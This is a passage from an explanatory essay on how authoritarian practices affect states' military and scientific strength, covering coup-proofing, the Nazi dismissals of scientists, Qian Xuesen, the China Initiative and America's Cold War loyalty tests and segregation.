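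Iraq is even more informative, because its practices changed while its ruler did not. Saddam Hussein began the war against Iran in 1980 with a heavily coup-proofed army, which performed poorly. After serious defeats in 1986, he gave his generals more freedom, promoted more of them for competence and allowed large-scale, realistic training. In 1988 Iraqi forces won a series of offensives. The reforms were not the only cause of these victories, since Iran was exhausted by then and Iraq was using chemical weapons on a large scale. But they did improve the army without making Iraq more democratic.

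Democracies can suffer the same damage, since an elected government can also send soldiers to police its citizens. Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs* summarises a statistical study by Vipin Narang and Talmadge, which found that the larger an army's role in its own country's internal affairs, the more likely the country was to be defeated. Causation may run both ways, though, because states that are already weak and divided are more likely to need soldiers at home.

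How a state treats the people it recruits from also affects how well its army fights. For *Divided Armies* (2020), Jason Lyall collected data on 250 conventional wars fought since 1800 and measured how far each army drew its soldiers from ethnic groups that the state discriminated against or repressed. The more unequal the army, the more its soldiers deserted, changed sides and died in battle, and the more its commanders used violence to keep them fighting. Soldiers whom the state has mistreated have less reason to risk their lives for it, and commanders who distrust them give them simpler tasks and watch them more closely.

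Lyall's measure is separate from regime type, so even a democracy should have this problem if it conscripts a persecuted minority, while a dictatorship that treats its ethnic groups equally should avoid it. The evidence on coup-proofing and inequality therefore supports a narrower claim than that democracies fight better: particular ways of controlling people weaken an army, and autocracies use them more often because they have more to fear from their own soldiers and subjects.

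### Kroenig's longer history

Wars are only part of a long rivalry. Matthew Kroenig's *The Return of Great Power Rivalry* (2020) combines the separate findings into one theory, in which open states grow faster, borrow more cheaply and attract talented immigrants. They also keep their alliances longer and provoke fewer hostile coalitions. Their armies can concentrate on foreign enemies, while autocracies must also guard against their own people. The National Interest's *Does Great-Power Competition Favor Autocracies?* cites the book's example of Sparta, which could not keep its soldiers away for more than forty days because its enslaved population might revolt.

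Kroenig supports the theory with statistics for 1815 to 2010. Democracies had a 28 percent chance of holding at least 1 percent of the world's power, compared with 20 percent for autocracies, and a 16 percent chance of ranking among the major powers, compared with 7 percent for autocracies. The most powerful state was a democracy 84 percent of the time.

The last figure rests on only two countries, Britain and the United States, which are the only leading powers he identifies in that period. A few countries also dominate the data on wars. According to Desch, Britain, Israel and the United States account for about 56 percent of the cases and 75 percent of the victories among the most democratic states in Reiter and Stam's data. Anything else these countries have in common, such as powerful allies, could produce the same pattern. Britain and the United States are also wealthy and protected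 by the sea, which makes it easier both to win wars and to sustain a democracy.

The results also depend on when each case study ends. Kroenig's account of Athens runs to 404 BC, the year Sparta defeated it. His account of Rome stops in 146 BC, when Rome was still a republic. Just over a century later, Rome became an autocracy under emperors. It then ruled the Mediterranean for several hundred more years, far longer than any modern democracy has led the world.

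Sam Wilkins, reviewing the book for The National Interest, objects that Kroenig credits democracies with attracting immigrants and keeping their promises, but doesn't discuss the effect of the American travel ban of 2017 and treats withdrawal from the nuclear agreement with Iran as a mere policy difference. This objection is central to the argument against imitation because, if the advantage comes from how democracies behave, a country can lose part of it while continuing to hold elections. Kroenig comes close to accepting this in the closing chapter, *Implications for American Leadership*, where he urges the United States to strengthen democratic government at home.

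### When a state changes its practices

The win rates are a poor guide to what happens when a democracy adopts authoritarian practices, because they compare countries that were already different. A democracy that misleads its legislature about a war or dismisses candid generals may still score above 6 on the Polity index, and would then fall in the same category as one that does neither.

Desch compares individual countries' records over time. If democracy itself helped countries win wars, a country's record should improve as it becomes democratic. Britain has won 35 of about 43 wars since 1648 (81 percent) and 8 of its 9 wars in the Correlates of War database, which begins in 1816 (89 percent). France won 58 percent of its wars over the longer period and 56 percent of those in the database. The difference between the two countries is much larger than the change within either. This counts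 against the idea that elections caused Britain's success, but hardly against the idea that limits on rulers did, because Parliament had restrained the crown for most of the years before Britain became a democracy.

French history also shows that military strength can outlast free government. The Revolution gave France an army of motivated citizens, and Desch notes that it remained formidable after Napoleon ended the country's democratic experiment. Undemocratic Prussia and Spain then used nationalism and similar tactics to help defeat him. A state that gives up its liberties may therefore keep winning for years with an army it built when it was freer, or with one that fights for the nation rather than for its form of government.

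Emergency measures do not always weaken a democracy. Britain and the United States directed their economies from the centre in the Second World War, more thoroughly than Nazi Germany did, and won. When a government is accountable to a legislature for its economic controls, those controls are not authoritarian practices in Glasius's sense.

A lasting change of regime may be more dangerous. Reiter and Stam found that the most democratic and most autocratic states tended to win, while those in between tended to lose. Desch suggests that these middle regimes fight badly because they are unstable and often in transition. If so, a democracy that moves towards autocracy could lose the advantages of open government long before it gained whatever advantages a settled dictatorship has. The pattern comes mostly from comparing different countries, though, so it doesn't show that any particular state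 would follow it.

Recent work has begun to examine what happens in democracies when civilians stop questioning soldiers. In *Binding militaries to democratic concepts*, Kenkel and Jenne (2025) studied Brazil and Chile, where elected governments leave much of security policy to the armed forces. They argue that this deference is a key reason for faulty threat assessments and declining military effectiveness. Reiter found a similar problem in Israel's decision to invade Lebanon in 1982, when poorly informed civilian leaders relied uncritically on military advice. Carrie Lee, writing in *Parameters*, the US Army War College's journal, describes the relationship between the military and the quality of a democracy as a gap in research on civil-military relations.

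Israel's experience in 1973 suggests why the harm from closed government is easy to miss. Prime Minister Golda Meir made decisions with a small circle of trusted colleagues, a system that became known as her "kitchen". Desch quotes Chaim Herzog, later president of Israel, who thought that the lack of checks and alternative assessments contributed to the government's failings before Egypt and Syria attacked. Herzog judged that the same habits became an asset once the war had begun.

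## Driving out scientists: Germany in 1933 and the United States since 1950

A government that chooses scientists for their loyalty or ancestry should get worse science, just as a ruler who promotes officers for loyalty gets a worse army. The effect on science is hard to test, because a country that persecutes its scientists is usually changing in many other ways too. The Nazi dismissals of 1933 come unusually close to a test because they emptied some university departments and left others in Germany almost untouched.

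### The dismissals as a natural experiment

On 7 April 1933, 67 days after the Nazis took power, a new law required civil servants "who are not of Aryan descent" to retire. Most German professors were civil servants. The law also covered people whose past politics made them suspect. At first it exempted Jewish professors who had held their posts since 1914, had fought in the First World War or had lost a father or son in it. After 1935 the government dismissed them too, and in 1938 it extended the dismissals to Austria.

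The universities lost roughly one in seven of their physicists and nearly one in five of their mathematicians. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) reports 93 dismissals among 535 chemistry professors and lecturers in Germany and Austria, or 17.4 percent. Eighty-seven percent of those dismissed were Jewish, and most of the others had a Jewish spouse.

Economists call an event like this a natural experiment, because it divides people or places into groups much as a researcher might. The law singled out scientists mainly by ancestry, not by the quality of their work, and some departments had far more Jewish scientists than others. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while many departments lost nobody. All the departments then operated under the same dictatorship, so if those that lost people did worse afterwards than those that did not,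 the losses are the likely reason.

*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016) compares the loss of scientists with the destruction of university buildings and laboratories by Allied bombing. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run (a standard deviation measures how widely results vary). Losing 10 percent of its buildings and equipment lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter as much. Bombed departments later recovered, but departments that had lost scientists were still behind in the long run. Losing a star scientist did much more damage than losing an ordinary one.

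In other studies, which Moser and colleagues summarise, Waldinger found that losing department colleagues did not worsen the work of the scientists who stayed. But the departments lost the dismissed scientists' own research and hired weaker replacements. Doctoral students in these departments also had less successful careers.

The four-to-one ratio may not hold today, when much research depends on particle accelerators and other very expensive equipment. The study also can't measure harm that every department suffered, such as isolation from foreign colleagues, so it may understate how much Nazi rule harmed German science. The harm it does measure came from persecution under a public law that targeted people mostly for their ancestry, which in Glasius's terms is more clearly illiberal than authoritarian. The case is strong evidence that expelling able people damages research, but much weaker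 evidence about the effects of secrecy or disinformation.

### What the émigrés did for American invention

A state that drives out scientists may strengthen its rivals as well as weaken itself. Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner, Edward Teller and Hans Bethe, all émigrés, were among the leading physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. But their contribution is hard to measure, since their work was often secret and they rarely patented it. Moser and colleagues therefore studied chemistry, where inventors rely on patents.

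Of the 93 dismissed chemists, 26 went on to work in the United States. German chemists as a whole held American patents in 166 technical classes. Émigrés to the United States held patents in 60 of these classes, and only other German chemists held patents in the remaining 106. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent more in the émigrés' classes than in the others. This means that a class in which Americans would otherwise have taken out 100 patents a year produced 131.

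This estimate would be too high if the émigrés happened to work in fields that were about to flourish in America anyway. A second analysis therefore used the fields in which the dismissed chemists had held patents before 1933, wherever those chemists later went, because the Nazis' choice of victims had nothing to do with a field's prospects in America. The estimate rose to 71 percent, which suggests that the United States had received less promising scientists and fields than it might have. British universities had hired many of the most prominent refugees, and American employers turned others away out of anti-Semitism. The chemical company Du Pont rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he looked too Jewish.

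Most of the gain came from inventors who were new to these fields. American inventors who already worked in them did not become more productive, but the émigrés attracted others, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. People who had invented something with an émigré were still patenting in these fields in the 1950s.

When the researchers allowed for each field's trend before 1933, the estimated effect fell more than in any of their other checks, so some of the growth may already have been under way. Foreign scientists also do not always raise the output of those already there. Moser and colleagues cite a study by George Borjas and Kirk Doran, which found that American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians arrived in their fields, possibly because they were competing for limited space in journals.

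Early departures also made later ones easier. *Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2022) found that dismissed academics were more likely to emigrate if they knew people who had left in 1933 or 1934, and that these contacts helped them reach the same destination. A country that loses a few well-connected researchers may therefore lose others later.

### Qian Xuesen

In 1950, the United States began to drive out one of its leading rocket scientists, Qian Xuesen (then spelled Tsien Hsue-shen). Qian had come from China as a student in 1935, become a professor at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945, the army made him a temporary colonel and sent him to Germany, where he questioned Wernher von Braun, the engineer behind the V-2 rocket.

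In the summer of 1950, amid the loyalty investigations of the early Cold War, the FBI accused Qian of being a communist and the government revoked his security clearance. In *A dragon in winter*, the space historian Dwayne Day traces the accusation to friendships and left-wing social gatherings of the late 1930s, when Qian was a graduate student. Two weeks after losing his clearance, Qian announced that he was moving to China for good. The FBI grew more suspicious when he began to pack his unclassified technical library. The government then kept him under virtual house arrest for five years, expecting his knowledge to go out of date. It never charged him with spying or proved that he was a communist.

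Qian had meanwhile decided to stay and clear his name. A State Department telegram of June 1954, *Secretary of State to the United States Delegation at the Geneva Conference*, named him as the only Chinese applicant so far whom the Defense Department would not release, and added that "he no longer wishes to leave". This is weak evidence of what he wanted, since he was living under surveillance. China's negotiator raised his case at talks in Geneva the next year (State Department, *Telegram 354 from Geneva*). Washington lifted the restriction on 3 August 1955 (State Department, *Telegram 678 to Geneva*), and Qian sailed in September. His obituary in The Independent calls this an apparent exchange for eleven captured American airmen. China's premier, Zhou Enlai, later said that getting Qian back was enough to make the talks worthwhile.

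A year after his return, Qian became director of the academy that developed China's missiles. *China's space development history* (Erickson, 2014) credits him with persuading Mao Zedong and Zhou to fund missiles ahead of aircraft, teaching his staff the theory they needed, and introducing a scheduling method that the US Navy had used for its Polaris missile. A former subordinate recalled that Qian's overall vision and organisation mattered most.

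UnHerd's *Why China is winning the weapons war* (2024) quotes the boldest estimate of how much he sped up China's weapons programme. Two American authors of the 1960s thought that without him, China's nuclear weapons and rockets would not have existed "until the late Seventies". China tested a bomb in 1964 and fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966, so their claim implies that he sped up the work by more than ten years.

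Little evidence supports so large a figure. Erickson notes that Qian doesn't appear to have played a decisive part in the nuclear programme, and he was far from alone in the missile programme. About a hundred other Western-trained specialists returned to China around the same time. In 1957 and 1958 the Soviet Union sent eleven R-2 rockets and a hundred experts, and China's first missile was a copy of the R-2. Qian was probably harder to replace after the Soviet advisers left in 1960. When the first Chinese-designed missile failed in 1962, he directed the investigation, and an improved version flew two years later.

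His biographer, Iris Chang, acknowledged that what he actually did in China remained obscure. It is reasonable to think he sped up the programme, but no one can say by how many years. The harm to American security is also uncertain because, as Day points out, China aimed these missiles at the Soviet Union for decades.

The accusation against Qian persisted after the evidence no longer supported it. In 1999, a congressional committee's report on China presumed that he had been a spy and stated that he had worked on the Titan missile. FAS's *Tsien Hsue-Shen and the Secret* points out that the government awarded the first Titan contract in October 1955, after Qian had left the country.

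### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. Many of its university cases concerned scientists who had not told their employers or the government about Chinese jobs or money. By September 2021 the department had prosecuted 12 people at academic institutions and convicted four, according to its own figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021). It presented no evidence of espionage or of the theft of trade secrets or intellectual property in any of those four cases. By then it had also brought 16 prosecutions outside universities over economic espionage and trade secrets, with four convictions or guilty pleas.

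Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to stand trial. He lost his job after his indictment and got it back after his acquittal, according to The China Project's *The China Initiative is dead, but its repercussions live on* (2022). Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, had not disclosed a part-time post in China. Thomas (2022) reports in *'China Initiative' Prosecutions Winding Down* that a judge threw out Tao's fraud convictions because prosecutors had not shown a scheme to deprive the university or its funders of anything. An appeals court overturned his last conviction, for a false statement, in 2024. The government did convict Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying to the FBI about his ties to China and failing to report Chinese income on his tax returns.

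The department dropped the name in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, conceded that it had "fueled a narrative of intolerance and bias", but according to ASEE Prism (2022) he also said that real concerns about national security had driven the department's actions. Bias is hard to prove from court records. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, a statistical study of the Economic Espionage Act, found that Asian defendants were significantly less likely than others to be convicted of espionage, which may mean that prosecutors charge innocent Asians more often. The study could not rule out that people of Chinese descent had also begun to commit more espionage.

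Few scientists went to court, but many more changed how they worked. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, also began to investigate undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 it had investigated at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and about 90 percent of the cases involved China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries.

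After 2018, the scientists with Chinese co-authors published about 2 percent fewer papers in the main medical database than expected from the comparison group, and citations of their papers there fell by about 10 percent. The fall began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was steeper for Asian scientists and in fields that depended more on NIH money. Scientists told the researchers that they had lost grants, students and collaborators, and were avoiding new projects with China.

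The drop in citations may overstate the harm to knowledge. Papers by Chinese and American co-authors probably have more readers in China, so part of the decline could reflect a smaller audience rather than worse work. The pandemic may also have contributed to the decline in the later years, when China's borders were closed. But joint projects take years to produce papers, so some of the harm may not appear in the data, which end in 2021.

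Fear was widespread among scientists of Chinese descent in the United States whom Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed for *Caught in the crossfire*, which received 1,304 replies. *In the aftermath of 'The China Initiative'* (2023) reports that 72 percent of respondents felt unsafe and 86 percent found it harder than five years earlier to recruit the best international students. About 45 percent were avoiding applications for federal grants, according to SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy. China Daily (2023), a state newspaper with an interest in the story, highlighted the 61 percent who had thought about leaving the country. People who felt threatened may have been more willing to answer, which would inflate these figures.

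To measure actual moves, Xie and colleagues traced the institutions that scientists listed on more than 200 million papers and found a steady increase in the number of Chinese-descent scientists returning to China. China was also offering better laboratories and salaries during those years, so the prosecutions cannot explain all of the increase. Jia and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that scientists in their affected group were more likely to emigrate after 2018. The China Initiative clearly frightened scientists and disrupted their work, but its effect on emigration is less certain.

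### Visas and research money in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 American policy began to affect scientists of every origin. The Trump administration cancelled thousands of research grants and announced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, which universities and technology companies use to hire foreign specialists. It also asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's 2026 budget by more than half, but Congress rejected most of the cut.

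Interest in leaving the United States rose quickly. In a March 2025 poll by the journal Nature, about 75 percent of the 1,600 scientists who responded were considering leaving the country, though respondents chose whether to take part. Applications through the journal's recruitment site are firmer evidence, because applying takes some effort. People in the United States sent 32 percent more applications for posts abroad in the first three months of 2025 than a year earlier. Fewer students also came from abroad. The Institute of International Education found that new international enrollment in the United States, across all subjects, fell 17 percent in autumn 2025.

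Other governments saw an opportunity to recruit scientists from the United States. The European Union set aside €500 million for 2025 to 2027 to attract researchers, and Canada announced a C$1.7 billion programme to recruit more than a thousand. But when Aix-Marseille University in France offered about 20 places to scientists leaving the United States, nearly 300 people applied. Many scientists who want to leave may not find a post, at least while the United States spends far more on research than any European country.

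A visa fee that officials announce openly, and that courts and Congress can overturn, is not an authoritarian practice in Glasius's sense. It can still turn away people who would have built new laboratories. The German evidence suggests that losing them would harm research for longer than a gap in funding would. However, Germany dismissed established professors all at once, while most of the people the United States is losing now are students and younger researchers, whose later work nobody can yet measure.

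### How repressive states excel in chosen fields

Germany built the world's first long-range ballistic missile, the V-2, several years after expelling its Jewish scientists. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. These successes are hard to reconcile with the claim that repression simply ruins technology.

Part of the explanation is that a dictator can concentrate money and skilled people on a few goals. Such a project can succeed technically and still be a poor use of both. Germany fired more than 3,000 V-2s without changing the course of the war, and more people died as forced labourers building the rocket than in its attacks. The Soviet bomb also owed much to espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled the Nazis, worked on the Manhattan Project and passed the design of its plutonium bomb to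 Moscow, which copied it.

A repressive state can also spare the scientists it needs most. Stalin's police sent Sergei Korolev, the engineer who later directed the launch of Sputnik, to a labour camp in 1938, then moved him to a prison design office because the state wanted his skills. In 1949 Soviet officials called off a conference that was expected to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics as bourgeois ideas. Historians usually link the decision to the Soviet atomic bomb, which depended on both theories.

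Soviet biologists had no such protection. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Stalin favoured, rejected modern genetics and taught that plants could inherit traits their parents had acquired from the environment. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist and a critic of Lysenko, died in prison in 1943. From 1948 until the mid-1960s, the authorities banned genetics from teaching and research. Soviet biology therefore missed much of the period when scientists elsewhere discovered the structure of DNA and worked out the genetic code. Officials could blame bad harvests on the weather or sabotage, so Lysenko's errors were harder to expose than a false theory of rockets, which would fail visibly at launch.

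China under Mao offers a closer comparison, because it protected its missile industry but neglected aviation, a similar industry. Erickson writes that Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw military research, shielded the missile academy from the political campaigns of the late 1950s. He reserved five sixths of its working hours for research instead of politics or manual labour, stopped the expulsion of recruits on political grounds and brought experts back from the countryside. During the famine, the academy's scientists received special food rations. The aviation industry had no comparable protector and suffered badly from ideological infighting. Missiles also had priority for funding, so political protection was not the only difference between the two industries.

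These cases weaken the claim that only free countries can lead in technology. They also suggest that repression did not produce the successes, since officials got results by exempting scientists from it. The exemption worked best where leaders already knew which field they needed. A liberal state that adopted the repression would be more likely to lose a scientist like Vavilov, in a field that no leader had thought to protect, than to repeat the successes in rocketry.

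### Keeping secrets without losing scientists

An open country also admits spies, as the case of Fuchs shows. China's efforts against the United States are extensive. CSIS's *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) lists 152 reported incidents, about three quarters of them since 2010, although better reporting may explain part of the rise. They include the theft of trade secrets from the telecommunications company Lucent and the hacking of a naval weapons centre that held data on nuclear weapons tests, and removing Chinese-born professors would not have prevented either.

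ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) describes such espionage as an organised system that combines hacking, theft by employees and technology transfer disguised as collaboration. But it also calls the movement of talent legitimate and even beneficial, so the policy question is how to stop the theft while keeping the talent.

A government can match its restrictions to the risk. It can limit access to a secret project, require researchers to disclose foreign income, or prosecute someone who steals a design, and leave everyone else alone. Emily Weinstein, an analyst quoted in Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart*, recommended enforcing research rules separately from pursuing spies. A scientist who fills in a grant form wrongly may deserve a penalty from the university, but treating the error as espionage frightens thousands of other scientists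 who have Chinese colleagues.

The same distinction applies within a February proposal by Burnham (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Burnham wants to block joint research with Chinese institutions that actively collaborate with the Chinese military, a rule based on what an institution does. But Burnham also wants wider screening of academics with "clear or suspected ties to Beijing". Suspected ties could mean a hidden contract with a military laboratory, or merely a degree from a Chinese university and parents in Shanghai.

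Even a narrow restriction can drive a scientist away if it rests on poor evidence. Two weeks after the FBI accused him, and before the government had detained him, Qian announced he was leaving. A prompt and fair hearing on his clearance might have kept him at Caltech. If the hearing had gone against him, the government could have barred him from classified work without holding him for five years.

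## The United States in the Cold War: limits on the security state, segregation and loyalty tests

Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 without having fought a direct war against the United States. The Cold War is the clearest modern case of a liberal state outlasting an authoritarian one. Throughout it, the United States held regular elections, and Congress voted on the defence budget. But southern states kept most Black citizens from voting until 1965, the FBI secretly disrupted lawful political groups, and the federal government supported dictators abroad. The United States may have won because of its freedoms, or it may have been rich enough to win despite its abuses.

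### Lasswell's prediction

Before the United States entered the Second World War, the political scientist Harold Lasswell (1941) described in *The Garrison State* how permanent danger could end democracy without a foreign conquest. Bombers exposed civilians to the same risks as soldiers. A nation where everyone was always in danger would have to organise all its work for war, and its leaders would judge every social change by what it added to fighting power. Businessmen, whom Lasswell called specialists on bargaining, would lose their dominance to specialists on violence. Modern war would require these new rulers, unlike traditional officers, to manage factories, staff and public opinion.

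The rulers of Lasswell's garrison state would also need war scares to make people accept fewer consumer goods. Scares that never led to war would lose their effect, and the rulers would then want real bloodshed. Lasswell didn't expect such a state to stagnate, since its scientists and engineers would still be looking for better weapons. He called this picture probable, not inevitable. He didn't count temporary emergency powers as a garrison state, because a garrison state had to be lasting and widely accepted.

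| Lasswell expected | The United States during the Cold War |
|---|---|
| Soldiers govern | Civilians kept control. Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur in 1951, and Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, cut military spending as president |
| Legislatures disappear and plebiscites replace elections | Congress and contested elections continued |
| The state suppresses rival parties | Two parties alternated in power, but the government prosecuted leaders of the Communist Party |
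| The state forces everyone to work | It drafted some young men into the army until 1973, but did not conscript labour |
| Rulers hold down civilian consumption | Consumption rose greatly |
| Rulers rely on war scares | Partly true: politicians exaggerated Soviet strength, as with the supposed "missile gap" |

The Soviet Union, with its single party, ceremonial legislature, labour camps and scarce consumer goods, came closer to Lasswell's garrison state than the United States did. Yet the Communist Party controlled the army, so soldiers did not rule there either. Lasswell called government by party officials the "party bureaucratic state", but treated it as a stage on the way to military rule.

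### A smaller security state than many wanted

Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) explains why the United States did not become a garrison state. Wars had built strong central governments in Europe, and the Cold War put similar pressure on Washington. But the American constitution divided power between the president and Congress, which made it hard to build a highly centralised state. Many Americans also distrusted government power on principle, including some of the officials who would have held it.

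Friedberg studied how the government obtained money, soldiers, weapons, military research and supporting industries between 1945 and about 1961. In each area, the policy that won demanded less from society and required a less intrusive state than the main alternative. Truman, for example, asked Congress in 1945 to give every young man a year of military training. Congress repeatedly declined and kept a draft that took only some of them. The government bought most of its weapons from private companies instead of making them in its own arsenals. Eisenhower feared that high taxes and deficits would damage the economy, so he relied on nuclear weapons, which cost less than matching the Soviet army soldier for soldier.

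American defence spending peaked at about 14 percent of national output in 1953, during the Korean War. It fell to about 9 percent by 1960 and below 5 percent in the late 1970s, then rose to about 6 percent in the mid-1980s. Soviet figures are much less certain. In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet defence spending from 6–8 percent of national output to 11–13 percent, and in the 1980s it put the share at 15–17 percent. For years the Soviet government published a defence budget of around 20 billion roubles. In 1989 its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that the real figure was 77 billion.

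Spending a larger share of output on the military does not by itself show that the Soviet system was worse at producing military power. If the Soviet economy was half the size of the American one, Moscow had to spend 12 percent of its output to match American spending of 6 percent. At 15 to 17 percent, it was spending the equivalent of 7.5 to 8.5 percent of American output. On that assumption, most of the difference in the two countries' shares came from the smaller Soviet economy, and the rest from the Soviet decision to spend more.

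Private firms also gave the United States an advantage that doesn't appear in spending figures. In the early 1960s the government bought almost all the integrated circuits that American companies made, mostly for missiles and spacecraft. The companies then found civilian customers, whose purchases paid for further improvements. Soviet planners kept much of their best technology inside secret military institutes, and in the late 1960s they chose to base their main range of civilian computers on IBM's designs. This is good evidence that private enterprise helped the United States but weaker evidence that accountable government did, because an autocracy that allowed firms to compete might gain the same advantage.

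Friedberg considers a rival explanation from the political scientist Stephen Krasner, that nuclear weapons let even a weak government build the world's most formidable military force. He replies that the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and still built an enormous state around its army. The comparison supports his argument but doesn't prove it, since the Soviet Union also had long land borders and controlled half of Europe by force.

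Other scholars think that the United States did build a garrison state. The Claremont Review of Books calls this the common academic view and cites Michael Hogan's *A Cross of Iron*, although Hogan too accepts that the outcome could have been much worse. The two sides disagree partly about what to compare the American state with. Friedberg grants that it was bigger and stronger in 1950 than in 1930, but compares it with what many influential people then thought survival required. That standard may be too generous, because Friedberg also concedes that a much smaller force might have deterred the Soviet Union equally well.

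Too little government could also have been dangerous. Friedberg thinks that if the most determined opponents of state power had prevailed, the United States would have abandoned its allies, possibly with catastrophic results. According to The National Interest's *Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State*, supporters of American intervention had long argued that isolation would itself produce a garrison state, because a United States alone against a hostile Europe would have to stay permanently mobilised.

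Racism was another reason some people resisted a stronger federal government. Friedberg points out that many southern Democrats who defended "states' rights" were racists. The limits on federal power that helped prevent a garrison state also helped southern states maintain segregation.

### How segregation damaged American standing

Segregation laws were public, so in Glasius's terms they were illiberal without necessarily being authoritarian. But southern officials also avoided answering to Black citizens by keeping them from voting, and white violence helped them do this. In 1946 four white men killed Macio Snipes, the only Black person in his Georgia district to vote in a state election that year.

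In *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative*, the legal historian Mary Dudziak (1988) used State Department records to trace how such events looked from abroad. Newspapers from Fiji to Moscow reported lynchings in the South. In 1947 a hotel in Biloxi, Mississippi, refused to let Haiti's agriculture minister stay or eat with the other guests at a conference he had been invited to, and he left without attending. In 1948 a Shanghai newspaper wrote that the United States might be able to dominate the world with the atomic bomb and the dollar, but would also need "a kind of moral superiority" to lead it.

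By 1949, the American embassy in Moscow considered the treatment of Black Americans one of the main themes of Soviet propaganda. Criticism from friendlier places is better evidence of harm, because Soviet newspapers would have attacked the United States over something else if not race. A writer for a conservative Greek newspaper, usually friendly to Americans, called race America's Achilles heel. The American consul in Dakar reported that school segregation had done more than anything else to lower American prestige among Africans there.

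These reports show real embarrassment, but they are not opinion surveys, and they don't show that any government sided with Moscow because of segregation. Newly independent countries had many other reasons to keep their distance from Washington, including its alliances with the European empires they had just left.

The reports influenced the government's position in court. In December 1952 the Justice Department filed a brief supporting the Black families in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court case on segregated schools. According to Dudziak (2004), in *Brown as a Cold War Case*, the only reason the department gave for taking part was the harm to foreign relations. The department argued that discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills" and makes friendly nations doubt America's commitment to democracy. The brief emphasized Washington, where restaurants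 and hotels sometimes turned away dark-skinned foreign officials until they proved they were not Americans.

In May 1954 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Within an hour the government's radio station, Voice of America, was broadcasting the news to Eastern Europe. The ruling appeared on the front page of every daily newspaper in India. The Soviet newspaper *Izvestia* dismissed it as a gesture "intended for export".

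Foreign opinion was only one influence on these events. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which brought the case, had campaigned against segregation for decades. Truman's adviser Clark Clifford had told him that Black voters would matter in the 1948 election. The Court's opinion doesn't mention foreign affairs, and Dudziak does not claim that the Cold War decided the justices' votes. The justices did know that American racism drew criticism abroad. When Justice William Douglas visited India in 1950, the first question he was asked was why America tolerated lynching.

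Opponents of integration appealed to the Cold War too. In *Brown and Red*, Briker and Driver (2022) show that governors, members of Congress and the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, described integration as a communist plot to strengthen central government and divide the country. At least one federal court had used anticommunism as a reason to reject a challenge to segregation before *Brown*. Because the Cold War gave both sides a patriotic argument, it does not by itself explain why the reformers won.

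### Better image, same schools

The Court's ruling changed schools much less than it changed America's reputation. In 1955 the justices told school districts to desegregate "with all deliberate speed", which allowed long delays. In the 1963–64 school year, only about 1 percent of Black children in the eleven former Confederate states attended school with white children.

In 1957 Eisenhower sent federal troops to protect nine Black students at Central High School in Little Rock, Arkansas, and foreign newspapers praised him. Arkansas later adopted a law that let officials decide, case by case, whether a child could change schools. Other southern states had similar laws, and officials could use them to keep most schools segregated without saying so. *The Little Rock Crisis and Foreign Affairs* (Dudziak 1997) reports that newspapers that had followed Little Rock in detail did not cover the Supreme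 Court decisions upholding such laws. It concludes that formal equality was enough to satisfy the Cold War's demand for reform.

The government also improved its image by restricting its critics. In 1951 William Patterson, a Black activist who led the left-wing Civil Rights Congress, took a petition about American racism to the United Nations in Paris. When he came home, officials seized his passport, saying that further travel would not be in the country's "best interest". This was an authoritarian practice meant to make American democracy look better. Meanwhile, the State Department sponsored trips by Black speakers who gave a more hopeful account.

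Foreign opinion helped put the federal government on the side of the Black families in a decisive case, but it did little to integrate schools. Most southern schools integrated only after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which let the government withhold money from segregated districts. Congress acted after years of protest by Black Americans, many of whom had risked their jobs and lives.

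### Loyalty tests

In March 1947 Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees. Each department set up a board that relied on FBI investigations and the attorney general's list of subversive organisations. At first the government dismissed people if it had "reasonable grounds" to believe them disloyal. In 1951 it lowered the standard to "reasonable doubt", which effectively made employees prove their innocence, as *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450 (1947, 1953)* explains. Officials then reopened the cases of 565 people they had already cleared. Eisenhower's 1953 order covered a wider range of "security risks", including gay people and alcoholics.

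Between 1947 and 1956 the government screened more than five million workers, according to the Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program*. About 2,700 were dismissed, roughly one in every 1,850, and another 12,000 resigned, but many more must have become careful about what they said and whom they met.

Soviet intelligence had recruited American officials in the 1930s and 1940s, so the danger was real. But the government identified the most important spies from defectors and decoded Soviet telegrams. The loyalty boards found only a few employees whose loyalty they could reasonably doubt, according to History.com's *Truman orders loyalty checks of federal employees*. The programme may also have deterred some spies or prompted them to resign, which the boards' findings would not show.

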